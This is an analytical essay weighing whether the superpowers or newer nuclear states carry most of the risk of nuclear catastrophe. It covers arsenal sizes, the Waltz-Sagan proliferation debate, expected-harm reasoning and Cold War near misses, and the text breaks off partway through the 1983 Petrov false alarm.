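# Superpowers versus proliferators as the main source of nuclear catastrophe risk

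## The question, the nuclear-armed states and how danger is measured

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and one bomb can destroy a city. The United States dropped two on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Scouras wrote in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) that a war in which the major powers used their entire arsenals would be far worse than any catastrophe in recorded history.

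Two groups of states have been blamed for that danger. The superpowers are the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, which built thousands of warheads. The proliferators are the states that acquired or sought the bomb after the first powers, or that gave others the means to make it. The superpowers have always had most of the warheads, but since the 1960s much policy has treated the next state to get the bomb as the chief danger.

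President John F. Kennedy gave an early version of this view in March 1963, five months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought him close to war with the Soviet Union. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said that without a ban on nuclear tests there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He called a world of 15 to 25 such states "the greatest possible danger and hazard". In August he singled out China. According to NZPA's *Kennedy Sees Chinese Threat*, a news agency report, he told reporters that if China got the bomb and kept its present attitude, it would create "a potentially more dangerous situation than any we have faced" since 1945. He said the Russians pursued their ends with "some caution".

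Kennedy was defending a treaty that needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and a frightening forecast helped his case, so his ranking is weak evidence about where the danger lay. But the ranking lasted, and the governments that concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 wrote in its preamble that the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). In 2010 the Obama administration's *Nuclear Posture Review Report* described the threat of global nuclear war as remote and the risk of a nuclear attack as growing, and it ranked nuclear terrorism as the most immediate danger. Collina noted in *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus* (2010) that terrorism and proliferation had never before topped the American list.

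Many governments see it differently. By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were joining a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all countries, including the superpowers, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the allies protected by the United States.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

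*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the best public estimates of each nuclear arsenal as of January 2026. A state's military stockpile is the warheads it could use. Its total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | First test | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
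| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | about 60 | about 60 |
| Israel | none listed | 90 | 90 |
| World | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Israel has no test date because it has never publicly acknowledged having nuclear weapons. Its policy is deliberate ambiguity, and outsiders infer that it has an arsenal.

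The United States and Russia hold about 83 per cent of usable warheads and almost 86 per cent of all warheads. India, Pakistan and North Korea together hold between 3 and 4 per cent of all warheads. The gap in readiness is wider, since nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads kept on high alert on ballistic missiles are American or Russian, with a smaller number French and British.

These estimates are getting harder to make. New START, the last treaty that required the United States and Russia to declare their deployed long-range forces, expired in February 2026. In March, the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda estimate 4,400. The difference is larger than the entire arsenal of either India or Pakistan.

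Not all nine nuclear-armed states fit neatly into the categories of superpower and proliferator. Britain and France are neither for most purposes, since they armed early and matter here mainly as NATO members in a possible war with Russia. Israel fits the definition of a proliferator but has no nuclear-armed rival next door. Iran has no bomb but still counts as a proliferator because it ran a focused programme to produce and test one, a conclusion Bunn (2026) draws from the Iranian nuclear archive in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. The proliferators that matter most here are India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran.

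China is the hardest state to place in this division. It legally belongs with the first powers, because Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, and China had done so a little over two years earlier. But it was widely feared as a newcomer at first, and American officials considered attacking its programme. Today it is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, though it keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage. Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as each superpower now stockpiles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).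 China therefore needs to be named separately, and its history shows that a danger that begins as proliferation may, sixty years later, be a danger from a great power.

### Three questions that get run together

Someone who names "the main nuclear danger" may be answering any of three questions: which states are most likely to use a nuclear weapon, which could cause a catastrophe (meaning nuclear use that kills at least 10 million people), or whose actions create the danger.

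The 2010 review illustrates the confusion. Its premise, that an attack had become more likely while global war had become remote, concerns the probability of use. Collina reports President Obama's conclusion that a nuclear exchange between nations was no longer the *greatest* threat. That conclusion also depends on how much worse a global war would be. Kennedy did touch on this difference in severity in the same answer in which he ranked proliferation first. He conceded that a newcomer's weapon would be "not nearly as good" as the superpowers' megaton bombs, but added that it would still be two or three times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

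The state most likely to use a nuclear weapon is not obviously a proliferator. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use one if Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive threatened Crimea. The counteroffensive never did, so nobody can check the estimate, but Russia has the largest arsenal in the world. Small arsenals could also cause a catastrophe. India and Pakistan have 360 warheads between them, and some of their cities are very crowded.

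Responsibility is the hardest of the three to determine, because the state that makes a war more likely may not be the one that fights it. Bunn thinks the recent wars against Iran have probably strengthened its motive to get a bomb, and he guesses that it is now more likely to have one within ten years than it was before. If Iran ever used that weapon, it would be unclear whether the danger had come from Iran or from the states that attacked it. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, makes a related complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states gave up the bomb on the understanding that the nuclear-armed states would move towards disarmament, and SIPRI quotes him as saying that the nuclear-armed states' build-ups undermine the treaty's legitimacy. If either of two governments could have prevented a war, each is fully a cause of it, so their shares of the blame add up to more than 100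 per cent.

### Expected harm

Scouras treats risk as having just two components, likelihood and severity. Unlike blame, these can be combined into one number, most simply by multiplying an event's probability by the deaths it would cause. The result is the event's expected harm.

Suppose one pair of rivals has a 1 in 100 chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 2 million people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of one that would kill 200 million.

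- First pair: 0.01 × 2 million = 20,000 expected deaths a year
- Second pair: 0.001 × 200 million = 200,000 expected deaths a year

The first pair is ten times more likely to fight, but a war between the second pair would be a hundred times worse, so the first pair's expected harm is a tenth of the second's. In general, the less likely war contributes more expected harm whenever the factor by which it is worse is larger than the factor by which it is less likely.

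The result depends on the estimates used. If smoke from the burning cities ruined harvests abroad, so that the smaller war killed 30 million people instead of 2 million, the first pair's expected harm would rise to 300,000 deaths and the ranking would flip, without any change in the odds of war. The dispute over the climatic effects of a regional war is therefore central to the comparison. The choice of threshold also matters, because a war that killed 2 million people would not meet the definition of a catastrophe given above and would be left out of a count of catastrophes.

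A second complication is that one war can lead to another. Scouras argues that small nuclear wars belong in any analysis of global catastrophe because they make larger ones more likely, partly by breaking the habit of non-use that has held since 1945. If one in twenty of the first pair's wars in the invented example drew in the second pair, that would add 0.01 × 0.05 × 200 million, or 100,000, expected deaths a year, five times as many as the smaller war causes directly. Arithmetic can't determine whether those deaths should count against the states that started the war or the states whose arsenals did the killing, so anyone answering "who carries most of the risk" has to state which way they are counting.

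These are chances per year, so even a small one adds up. A steady 1 in 1,000 comes to nearly 10 per cent over a century.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Nuclear use is deliberate when a leader chooses it based on accurate information, inadvertent when a leader launches mistakenly believing the country is under attack, and accidental when a weapon goes off without any leader's order.

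Bunn lists six motives for a deliberate first strike: pre-empting an attack that seems imminent, stopping a rival from acquiring a dangerous capability, saving the regime when there seems to be no other way, securing a major conquest, coercing an opponent, and firing the weapons for fear of otherwise losing them. He writes that governments have planned or considered all six kinds of action. He lists separately false alarms, which he describes as a "deliberate decision, but mistake", unauthorised use by commanders in the field, and escalation from an accident. As defined above, a launch caused by a false alarm is inadvertent use, and an unauthorised launch is accidental use. A pre-emptive strike is deliberate if the enemy was about to attack and inadvertent if it was not, but the leader ordering it may be unable to tell which is the case.

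These routes do not threaten all rivals equally. A launch on false warning requires missiles that are ready to fire and a plan to launch them before incoming missiles land. The United States and Russia have had both for decades, and they guard against error by requiring two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack. China appears to be building a similar system, according to Kristensen and Korda. India and Pakistan have mostly kept warheads apart from launchers, which leaves less room for a mistaken launch within minutes. But both field missiles that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, as do China, North Korea and Russia, so a government under missile attack in a conventional war may not know whether the incoming warheads are nuclear.

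### What the evidence can show

We can learn little about either superpowers or proliferators from the only nuclear war, because the United States used the bomb in 1945, when no other state had one. Every confrontation since then between nuclear-armed states has ended without nuclear use. If the yearly chance of nuclear war has been constant since 1945, 81 years without one are consistent with any yearly chance from almost zero to about 3.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That range is too wide to show whether nuclear war was unlikely or the world was lucky to avoid it, and it cannot be divided among rivals.

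So the evidence has to be indirect. Theory offers reasons why a new nuclear state might be more reckless or more careful than an old one, but without cases to test them, each side can keep adding reasons. Case histories show how leaders and launch crews behaved under pressure. The American record is much more open than the Pakistani or North Korean one, though, so a superpower can look accident-prone simply because its accidents are on record. Wars and armed disputes that stopped short of nuclear use are common enough to compare statistically, but applying the results to nuclear war assumes that whatever makes small conflicts frequent also makes nuclear ones likely. Climate simulations can estimate how severe a specified nuclear war would be, but not how likely it is.

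The remaining method is to estimate the probability directly, but such estimates vary widely. Kennedy thought that during the Cuban crisis the odds of the Soviets going to war were between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at no more than 1 in 100. Comparing the two, Scouras points out that neither man knew when he made his estimate how close a Soviet submarine had come to firing a nuclear torpedo, though he doubts that knowing this would necessarily have changed their estimates. Surveys of experts also show wide disagreement; in one from 2005, the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has set since 1947 to show how near the world is to disaster, did not reflect the Cuban crisis because its editors move it only every few years. Still, calculating expected harm requires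 a probability, and informed guesses are the only source that supplies one directly.

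## Theories of why new nuclear states would be more dangerous, or less

The spread of nuclear weapons looks dangerous for two reasons. Every nuclear-armed state has some chance of using its weapons, so more such states mean more chances of use. New nuclear states may also be less stable, less competent or on worse terms with their neighbours than the states that armed first. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz described this reasoning and rejected it in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), and scholars have argued about his paper ever since. They call those who agree with him proliferation optimists and those who disagree proliferation pessimists.

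Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, points out that optimists and pessimists judge new nuclear states by the same three tests. A rival must not attack the state while it is still building its arsenal. Enough of the state's weapons must be able to survive an attack for it to strike back. No weapon may go off by accident or without authorization. Optimists think almost any state will pass, because failing could mean its destruction. Pessimists agree that every state wants to pass but doubt that this is enough.

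### Waltz's case for small arsenals

Waltz argues that a government can sensibly start a conventional war that it will probably win, since even defeat would do it only limited harm. But before attacking a nuclear-armed state, it would have to be sure of success, because a few surviving warheads could destroy several of its cities. Such certainty is hard to get. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba would destroy 90 per cent of them, but would not guarantee 100 per cent.

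Kenneth Waltz argued that a small nuclear force deters about as well as a large one, provided a rival believes that some of it would survive an attack. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had held that to deter the Soviet Union, the United States had to be able to destroy at least a fifth of its population and half of its industry. Waltz thought this absurdly high, and asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. He suggested that a poor state could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, and let its enemies guess at a larger number.

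He also expected weak states to be more careful than strong ones. A small state need only threaten to defend itself, which is easier to believe than a superpower's promise to risk its own cities for an ally. And NATO, rather than a new nuclear state, planned to use nuclear weapons in battle if its conventional forces could not hold.

Waltz did not want every country to have nuclear weapons, but he thought gradual spread was better than no spread or rapid spread. He accepted that small nuclear states might one day destroy each other, but expected the superpowers to stay out of such a war and its effects to remain local. "As ever, the biggest international dangers come from the strongest states," he wrote. This is plausible as a claim about severity. He also claimed that spread adds little danger for the rest of the world, but that is wrong if the superpowers join the war or if smoke from a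 regional war ruins harvests elsewhere. He wrote before scientists had raised the possibility of nuclear winter.

### Sagan's reply

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), a book-length debate with Waltz, Scott Sagan accepts that leaders intend to act rationally. But military organisations, rather than leaders, guard, move and maintain the weapons. Sagan argues that these organisations, like other large ones, follow fixed routines, pursue their own interests and seldom learn until something has gone wrong.

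Sagan thinks military officers lean towards preventive attack because they are trained to defeat the enemy, like to take the initiative, and regard the postwar world as the politicians' job. General Nathan Twining of the US Air Force argued in 1953 that the United States might have to risk general war before the Soviet Union became able to destroy it. President Eisenhower rejected such advice. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Sagan fears that a new nuclear state may have nobody able to reject such advice. When he wrote, Pakistan's army had ruled directly for more than half of the country's history, and in 1965 a military-controlled government had attacked India over Kashmir before an expected Indian build-up was complete. Waltz had argued that soldiers may be more cautious than civilians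 because they dislike uncertainty, and the example of Eisenhower, a retired general, gives that view some support.

Armed services don't tend to build survivable forces on their own either. In the mid-1950s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, planned to send them in a crisis to overseas bases that a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed. It changed the plan only after civilian analysts from the RAND Corporation bypassed it and went to senior air force leaders. The navy's leadership resisted the missile submarines that became the least vulnerable part of the arsenal. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s. China's case also supports Waltz's view, though, because neither superpower attacked it during those years.

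Both superpowers built far more weapons than Waltz's theory says they needed, which he blamed on "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan replies that the same kind of thinking can also leave a state with too few weapons that would survive an attack. The excess is also a problem for the wider theory of a "nuclear revolution", which Avey (2023) summarises as the view that nuclear weapons make victory impossible and so leave arms races without a purpose.

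On accidents, he gives five reasons to expect worse from newcomers:

- Poor states can afford fewer safety devices. UN inspectors thought the Iraqi bomb design they found after the 1991 Gulf War might go off if a rifle bullet hit it.
- Secret programmes escape outside scrutiny, and their engineers cannot run full tests of safer designs.
- Neighbours get very little warning. The superpowers had many hours in the age of bombers, and faced warning times under ten minutes only in the 1970s.
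- A leader who fears dying in a first strike may hand launch authority to subordinates. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave officers authority to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed that nuclear weapons had hit Baghdad.
- Political turmoil leads people to take risks. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, a Chinese marshal had a test missile fired 800 kilometres across China with a live nuclear warhead on board.

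### Why Sagan's evidence also counts against the superpowers

Most of Sagan's detailed evidence is American. He defends this by arguing that more of the American record is public and that the United States is a hard test for his theory. If a professional military under firm civilian control made these mistakes, others will presumably make worse ones.

That inference works fairly well for preventive war, because civilian control was the safeguard and some new nuclear states lack it. It works less well for accidents. The American arsenal differed from a new one in size and readiness as well as in how well it was managed, and its size and readiness may have caused its accidents.

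Sagan borrows his theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable over time in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In such a system, the parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily follow, and each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack in which to catch an error. Careful staff and backup devices do not remove the problem, and backups can add to it. Sagan's example of such a backup is an American bomber, armed with thermonuclear weapons, that circled above a warning radar in Greenland so that its crew could tell a broken radio link from a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed near the radar base. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have looked like a Soviet attack.

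By Perrow's criteria, the worst arsenal has thousands of warheads on bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, tied to warning sensors and ready to fire within minutes. A few dozen warheads stored apart from their missiles make a simpler system with more slack. Knopf cites Jordan Seng's work on the advantages that small nuclear states have in command and control. Sagan concedes much of this. He writes that the safety problems of new nuclear states will stay largely dormant until those states deploy assembled weapons, and he recommends that the United States and Russia copy some of these states by keeping very small forces, storing weapon components apart from delivery systems, and putting civilians in control of the warheads.

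The risk of accidents depends on how well a state manages its arsenal and on how large and ready to fire that arsenal is. New nuclear states may well manage their arsenals worse, but the superpowers' arsenals are far larger and more ready to fire. Theory alone doesn't show which matters more, and the newcomers' advantage in size and readiness may not last. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) notes that many people believe high alert strengthens deterrence, though it makes an accidental launch more likely. A state with few weapons and a strong enemy next door has a good reason to put its weapons on alert.

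### Counting pairs

If a war needs two sides, the danger seems to grow much faster than the number of nuclear states, because *n* states make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Two states make one pair, nine make 36, and a tenth would add nine more.

But most of these pairs have nothing to fight about. Britain and France are allies, and France and India have no obvious quarrel that could end in nuclear war. A generous list of today's rivals has about seven pairs: Russia with each of the United States, Britain and France; the United States with China and with North Korea; and India with Pakistan and with China. A war between Russia and any of its three rivals would probably be a war with all three, because they are NATO allies. When North Korea became the ninth nuclear-armed state, it added eight pairs but only one serious rivalry, with the United States.

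The formula also gives every pair of states equal weight, so India and Pakistan count as much as the United States and Russia. It does capture the fact that a newcomer's enemies matter. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, worries that several regional nuclear rivalries may be harder to manage than the Cold War was. This is a better version of the argument because it considers the number of rivalries and how they interact. India, for instance, has to think about China as well as Pakistan.

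### Intriligator and Brito's models

*Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), by the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito, argues that a new nuclear state can lower the chance of deliberate nuclear war, because anyone planning an attack has one more possible retaliator to fear, but raises the chance of accidental war. Baum and colleagues found only a handful of attempts to model the probability of nuclear war, and this paper is the first of two by Intriligator and Brito.

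Suppose, for simplicity, that each of *n* states has the same small yearly chance *p* of starting a deliberate nuclear war. The total yearly chance is then roughly *n* × *p*. A new nuclear state raises *n*, but it may also lower *p* by making every state more careful. The total chance falls only if the drop in *p* outweighs the rise in *n*.

- From two states to three, the total falls only if *p* drops by more than a third.
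- From nine states to ten, it falls only if *p* drops by more than a tenth.

An argument that new nuclear states make others more cautious must therefore also show how much more cautious. Brito and Intriligator themselves wrote in *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996) that most models in economics and political science cannot predict the size of the change, and they advised treating the formal debate with caution. They thought accident or inadvertence was probably the dominant factor.

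Nothing comparable offsets the risk of accidents, because each arsenal adds its own chance of one and a neighbour's caution does not prevent equipment faults. But some arsenals can add much more risk than others. If two superpowers each had a 1 in 500 yearly chance of an accidental launch and a newcomer had a 1 in 5,000 chance (invented figures), the newcomer would raise the total by only 5 per cent. Proliferation would have made accidental war more likely, but nearly all the risk would still come from the superpowers.

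### The stability-instability paradox

If Waltz is right that neither of two nuclear rivals would ever start an all-out war, each can attack the other on a small scale without much fear of escalation. This is the stability-instability paradox, and the Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* (2025) offers it as one explanation of why India and Pakistan keep fighting although both have nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) derived the paradox from a simple model of bargaining and war, and found that more stable nuclear balances are associated with more conventional conflict.

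Waltz claimed that nuclear states don't want to fight each other at all. Yet he also observed that the United States could fight for years in South-East Asia because neither superpower had a vital interest at stake there. The superpowers could fight far from home, but India and Pakistan share a border and a territorial dispute, so their limited wars take place close to things both governments consider vital.

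The paradox depends on confidence that fighting will stay limited, and that confidence may be mistaken. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model in which a conventional war can turn nuclear by accident, and the risk depends partly on how long the fighting lasts. In this model, the nuclear era is more peaceful than it would otherwise be, but the conflicts that occur may be more aggressive and decisive. A long record of small wars that ended without nuclear use is therefore weak evidence that the next one will end the same way.

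### Has fear of proliferators been exaggerated?

In *How Dangerous?* (2020), the historian Francis Gavin distrusts both theories because scholars worked them out largely by deduction, and the archives show a messier history. He also thinks fear of new nuclear states has been out of proportion. After China's first test in October 1964, President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. It considered options from forcing existing nuclear states to disarm to helping friendly states get nuclear weapons, and it recommended making non-proliferation a far higher priority.

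The Chinese case looks like a false alarm. In *Article Review 1*, a review of an article by Gavin, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) recalls that China in the early 1960s had invaded India and threatened Taiwan, and that its policies had starved tens of millions of its own people. He cites Gavin's finding that China became, if anything, less aggressive after it got the bomb. Kennedy's fear of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 also proved wrong.

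This evidence is weaker than it looks. China is only one case, and the forecast may have failed because governments acted on it. Gavin admits that costly American policies may have prevented a nuclear tragedy, and that this is hard to prove or disprove.

Gavin and Mueller also disagree about the superpowers. Gavin holds that one or two crude bombs, however horrific, could never compare with a full thermonuclear exchange, and he believes the danger was greater in the Cold War. Mueller thinks there was little to deter even then, because nobody was planning aggression like Hitler's, and he likens the nuclear hysteria of the time to farce. Gavin's view implies that the superpowers posed most of the danger, while Mueller's implies that there was little danger from them or from new nuclear states. Gavin's comparison also omits medium-sized arsenals, such as the 360 warheads that India and Pakistan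 have between them.

Matthew Kroenig, Trager's co-author, argues that the optimists' reasoning undermines itself. Nuclear weapons deter only if leaders have reason to fear that a crisis will escalate, and they would have none if nuclear war were practically impossible. So if the weapons do deter, the risk must be real, and every new nuclear rivalry adds to it. An optimist can answer that a tiny chance of losing several cities is enough to deter, so the added risk may be tiny too, though neither side can quantify it.

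A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a good reason not to encourage proliferation, but it doesn't show which states are more dangerous, because deterrence between the superpowers also has to work every time.

### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What the record should show |
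|---|---|
| Waltz | Rivals grow more cautious once both have the bomb, and fight less |
| Sagan | New states, above all those where the army dominates, have more preventive attacks, exposed forces and accidents |
| Perrow | Dangerous accidents cluster in large, complex arsenals on high alert, whoever runs them |
| Pair-counting, corrected | Risk jumps when a newcomer has a nuclear-armed enemy, and hardly changes otherwise |
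| Brito and Intriligator | Accident and error bring states closer to nuclear war than deliberate plans do |
| Stability-instability paradox | Nuclear rivals fight many limited conflicts and no all-out wars |
| Gavin and Mueller | Feared newcomers turn out to behave much like older nuclear states |

All of these theories are compatible with the absence of nuclear war since 1945, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from near misses and smaller wars. Serious and repeated accidents in the well-run American arsenal would favour Perrow, while a higher accident rate per warhead in small arsenals would favour Sagan. Less fighting between India and Pakistan after both got the bomb would support Waltz. More frequent fighting would fit the stability-instability paradox, as long as it stayed limited.

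## Close calls between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia

Most of the known incidents that might have started a nuclear war by mistake involved the superpowers. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, nine of them involving American, Soviet or Russian forces. Open archives explain part of that share. Lewis and colleagues warn that the lack of known incidents in China or North Korea does not prove safety there.

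One way to judge how close an incident came to nuclear war is to ask what else would have had to go wrong. A faulty sensor starts a war only if its operators believe the warning, commanders pass it up, and a leader orders a launch before anyone finds the fault. Historians often agree about the first failure but disagree about whether the later checks would have prevented a launch.

### The Cuban missile crisis and submarine B-59

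In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and prepared to invade the island while he negotiated with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) finds it sobering that Kennedy would enter such a confrontation when he put the chance of war as high as 50% and some estimates of the deaths it would cause exceeded 200 million.

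On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis, people far below the two leaders also had access to nuclear weapons. Captain Charles Maultsby, flying an American U-2 spy plane near the North Pole, strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters chased him, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska. The F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because US forces were on raised alert. Only the president was supposed to authorise their use, but according to research by Michael Dobbs and Scott Sagan, cited by Lewis and colleagues, a pilot alone in his cockpit could fire one by pushing a few buttons. The Soviet fighters ran short of fuel and turned back. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not learn that a plane was missing until about an hour and 40 minutes after it had crossed the border.

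The submarine incident of the same day is better known but much harder to reconstruct. Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October, each with a nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The US Navy, unaware of the torpedoes, hunted the submarines with ships and aircraft and dropped explosive charges the size of hand grenades to signal them to surface. The United States had described this procedure to the Soviet Union in advance, but the submarine commanders said decades later that they never received the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) says that one of the submarines, B-59, did receive it.

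B-59 had almost no battery charge left by that evening, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. The incident became famous through the account of Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes temperatures of 45 to 50°C, higher in the engine compartment, and men fainting from the bad air while charges exploded beside the hull for about four hours. After one louder blast, Savitsky ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He shouted that war might already have started above them and that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. He then calmed down, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface.

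In Orlov's account, Arkhipov is one of two men whom the captain of B-59 consulted before changing his mind. Orlov describes no vote and no refusal, but popular versions describe a vote that Arkhipov alone blocked. Lewis and colleagues do report that a launch from B-59 needed the agreement of three senior officers, and Baum and colleagues repeat a version in which Arkhipov refused his consent.

In a rival account, the crisis came after the submarine had surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other three submarines, said in a 2012 interview that American planes and ships had startled Savitsky as he came up to the conning tower in the dark. Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the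 tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and he called the captain back. Nobody passed Savitsky's order about the torpedo to the torpedo officer. The National Security Archive (2022), which published this account, adds that neither Ketov nor Orlov witnessed the exchange on the tower.

Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, at a conference in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he recalls planes 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells. He says that a captain could have dived on instinct and then treated the encounter as war, but he presents this as a hypothetical and leaves out his own role. He was also defending the Soviet navy against a newspaper story he thought slanderous, so his silence about his role proves little. Drent doubts there was gunfire, at least from the US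 Navy's Tracker aircraft, which carried no machine guns.

The case that a deliberate launch was never near also rests partly on Orlov. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that he saw the main danger as an accident caused by exhausted men working failing machines, rather than a captain firing without permission. The other submarine commanders did not believe that Savitsky had given the order at all. Since the alarming story and the reassuring judgement come largely from one man, it would be a mistake to treat them as conflicting accounts from two witnesses.

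Sources disagree even about the rules for using the torpedo. The National Security Archive says the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. The Russian journalist whom Drent summarises says only a special order from the defence minister could release it. On a third submarine, B-130, the captain had his torpedo tubes prepared in order to impress the political officer. The officer responsible for the nuclear weapon told him that he needed permission from headquarters to arm it.

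The evidence seems fairly solid that a captain cut off from Moscow had a nuclear torpedo, believed for a time that he was under attack, and probably spoke of firing it. Other officers still had to agree, and the crew had to ready and aim the torpedo. Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have replied with nuclear weapons if they had fired, and the American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. Nobody can know whether the two governments would then have kept the fighting at sea.

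### Two false alarms in American computers

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. A technician at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, had loaded a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a live computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the warning system sent the false data across the American nuclear command network. NORAD's staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Relations with Moscow were calm enough at the time that people doubted the warning from the start.

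Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent President Jimmy Carter a message asking what kind of mechanism allowed such incidents. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, said that alerts like this one were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. NORAD then changed its standards for the evidence needed to support a launch.

Seven months later, a failed computer chip caused a false alarm. According to Lewis and colleagues, General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 02:26 on 3 June 1980 to report 220 incoming missiles, then called again to correct the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from waking the president when Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system had detected an attack. This often-repeated story may not be true. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone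 Call* places the call in 1979, and Odom's notes from the time, made public in 2020, cast doubt on whether it happened. Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in his memory.

Official papers show that a fault recurred after engineers thought they had dealt with it. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, they changed the computer program to recognise the same error. A similar error occurred on 6 June, and the new code did not identify it immediately, according to a government account held by the National Security Archive. Bomber crews started their engines, though no aircraft taxied or took off. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June, but this time the warning did not reach the level at which senior officers confer to assess the threat. After the third incident in two weeks,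 Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

Neither the tape nor the chip brought the United States near a decision to launch, because other sensors contradicted the computers within minutes. The Americans doubted the 1979 warning partly because relations between the two governments were calm, and the worry is that a false warning could come during a crisis. One did during the Cuban crisis, when, as Baum and colleagues note, the Americans briefly mistook a satellite for a nuclear missile heading for Florida.

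### Petrov's alarm

Soviet-American relations were bad in September 1983. Soviet fighters had just shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and President Ronald Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" that spring. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, an alarm went off at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report this at once, and his superiors would then have had eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

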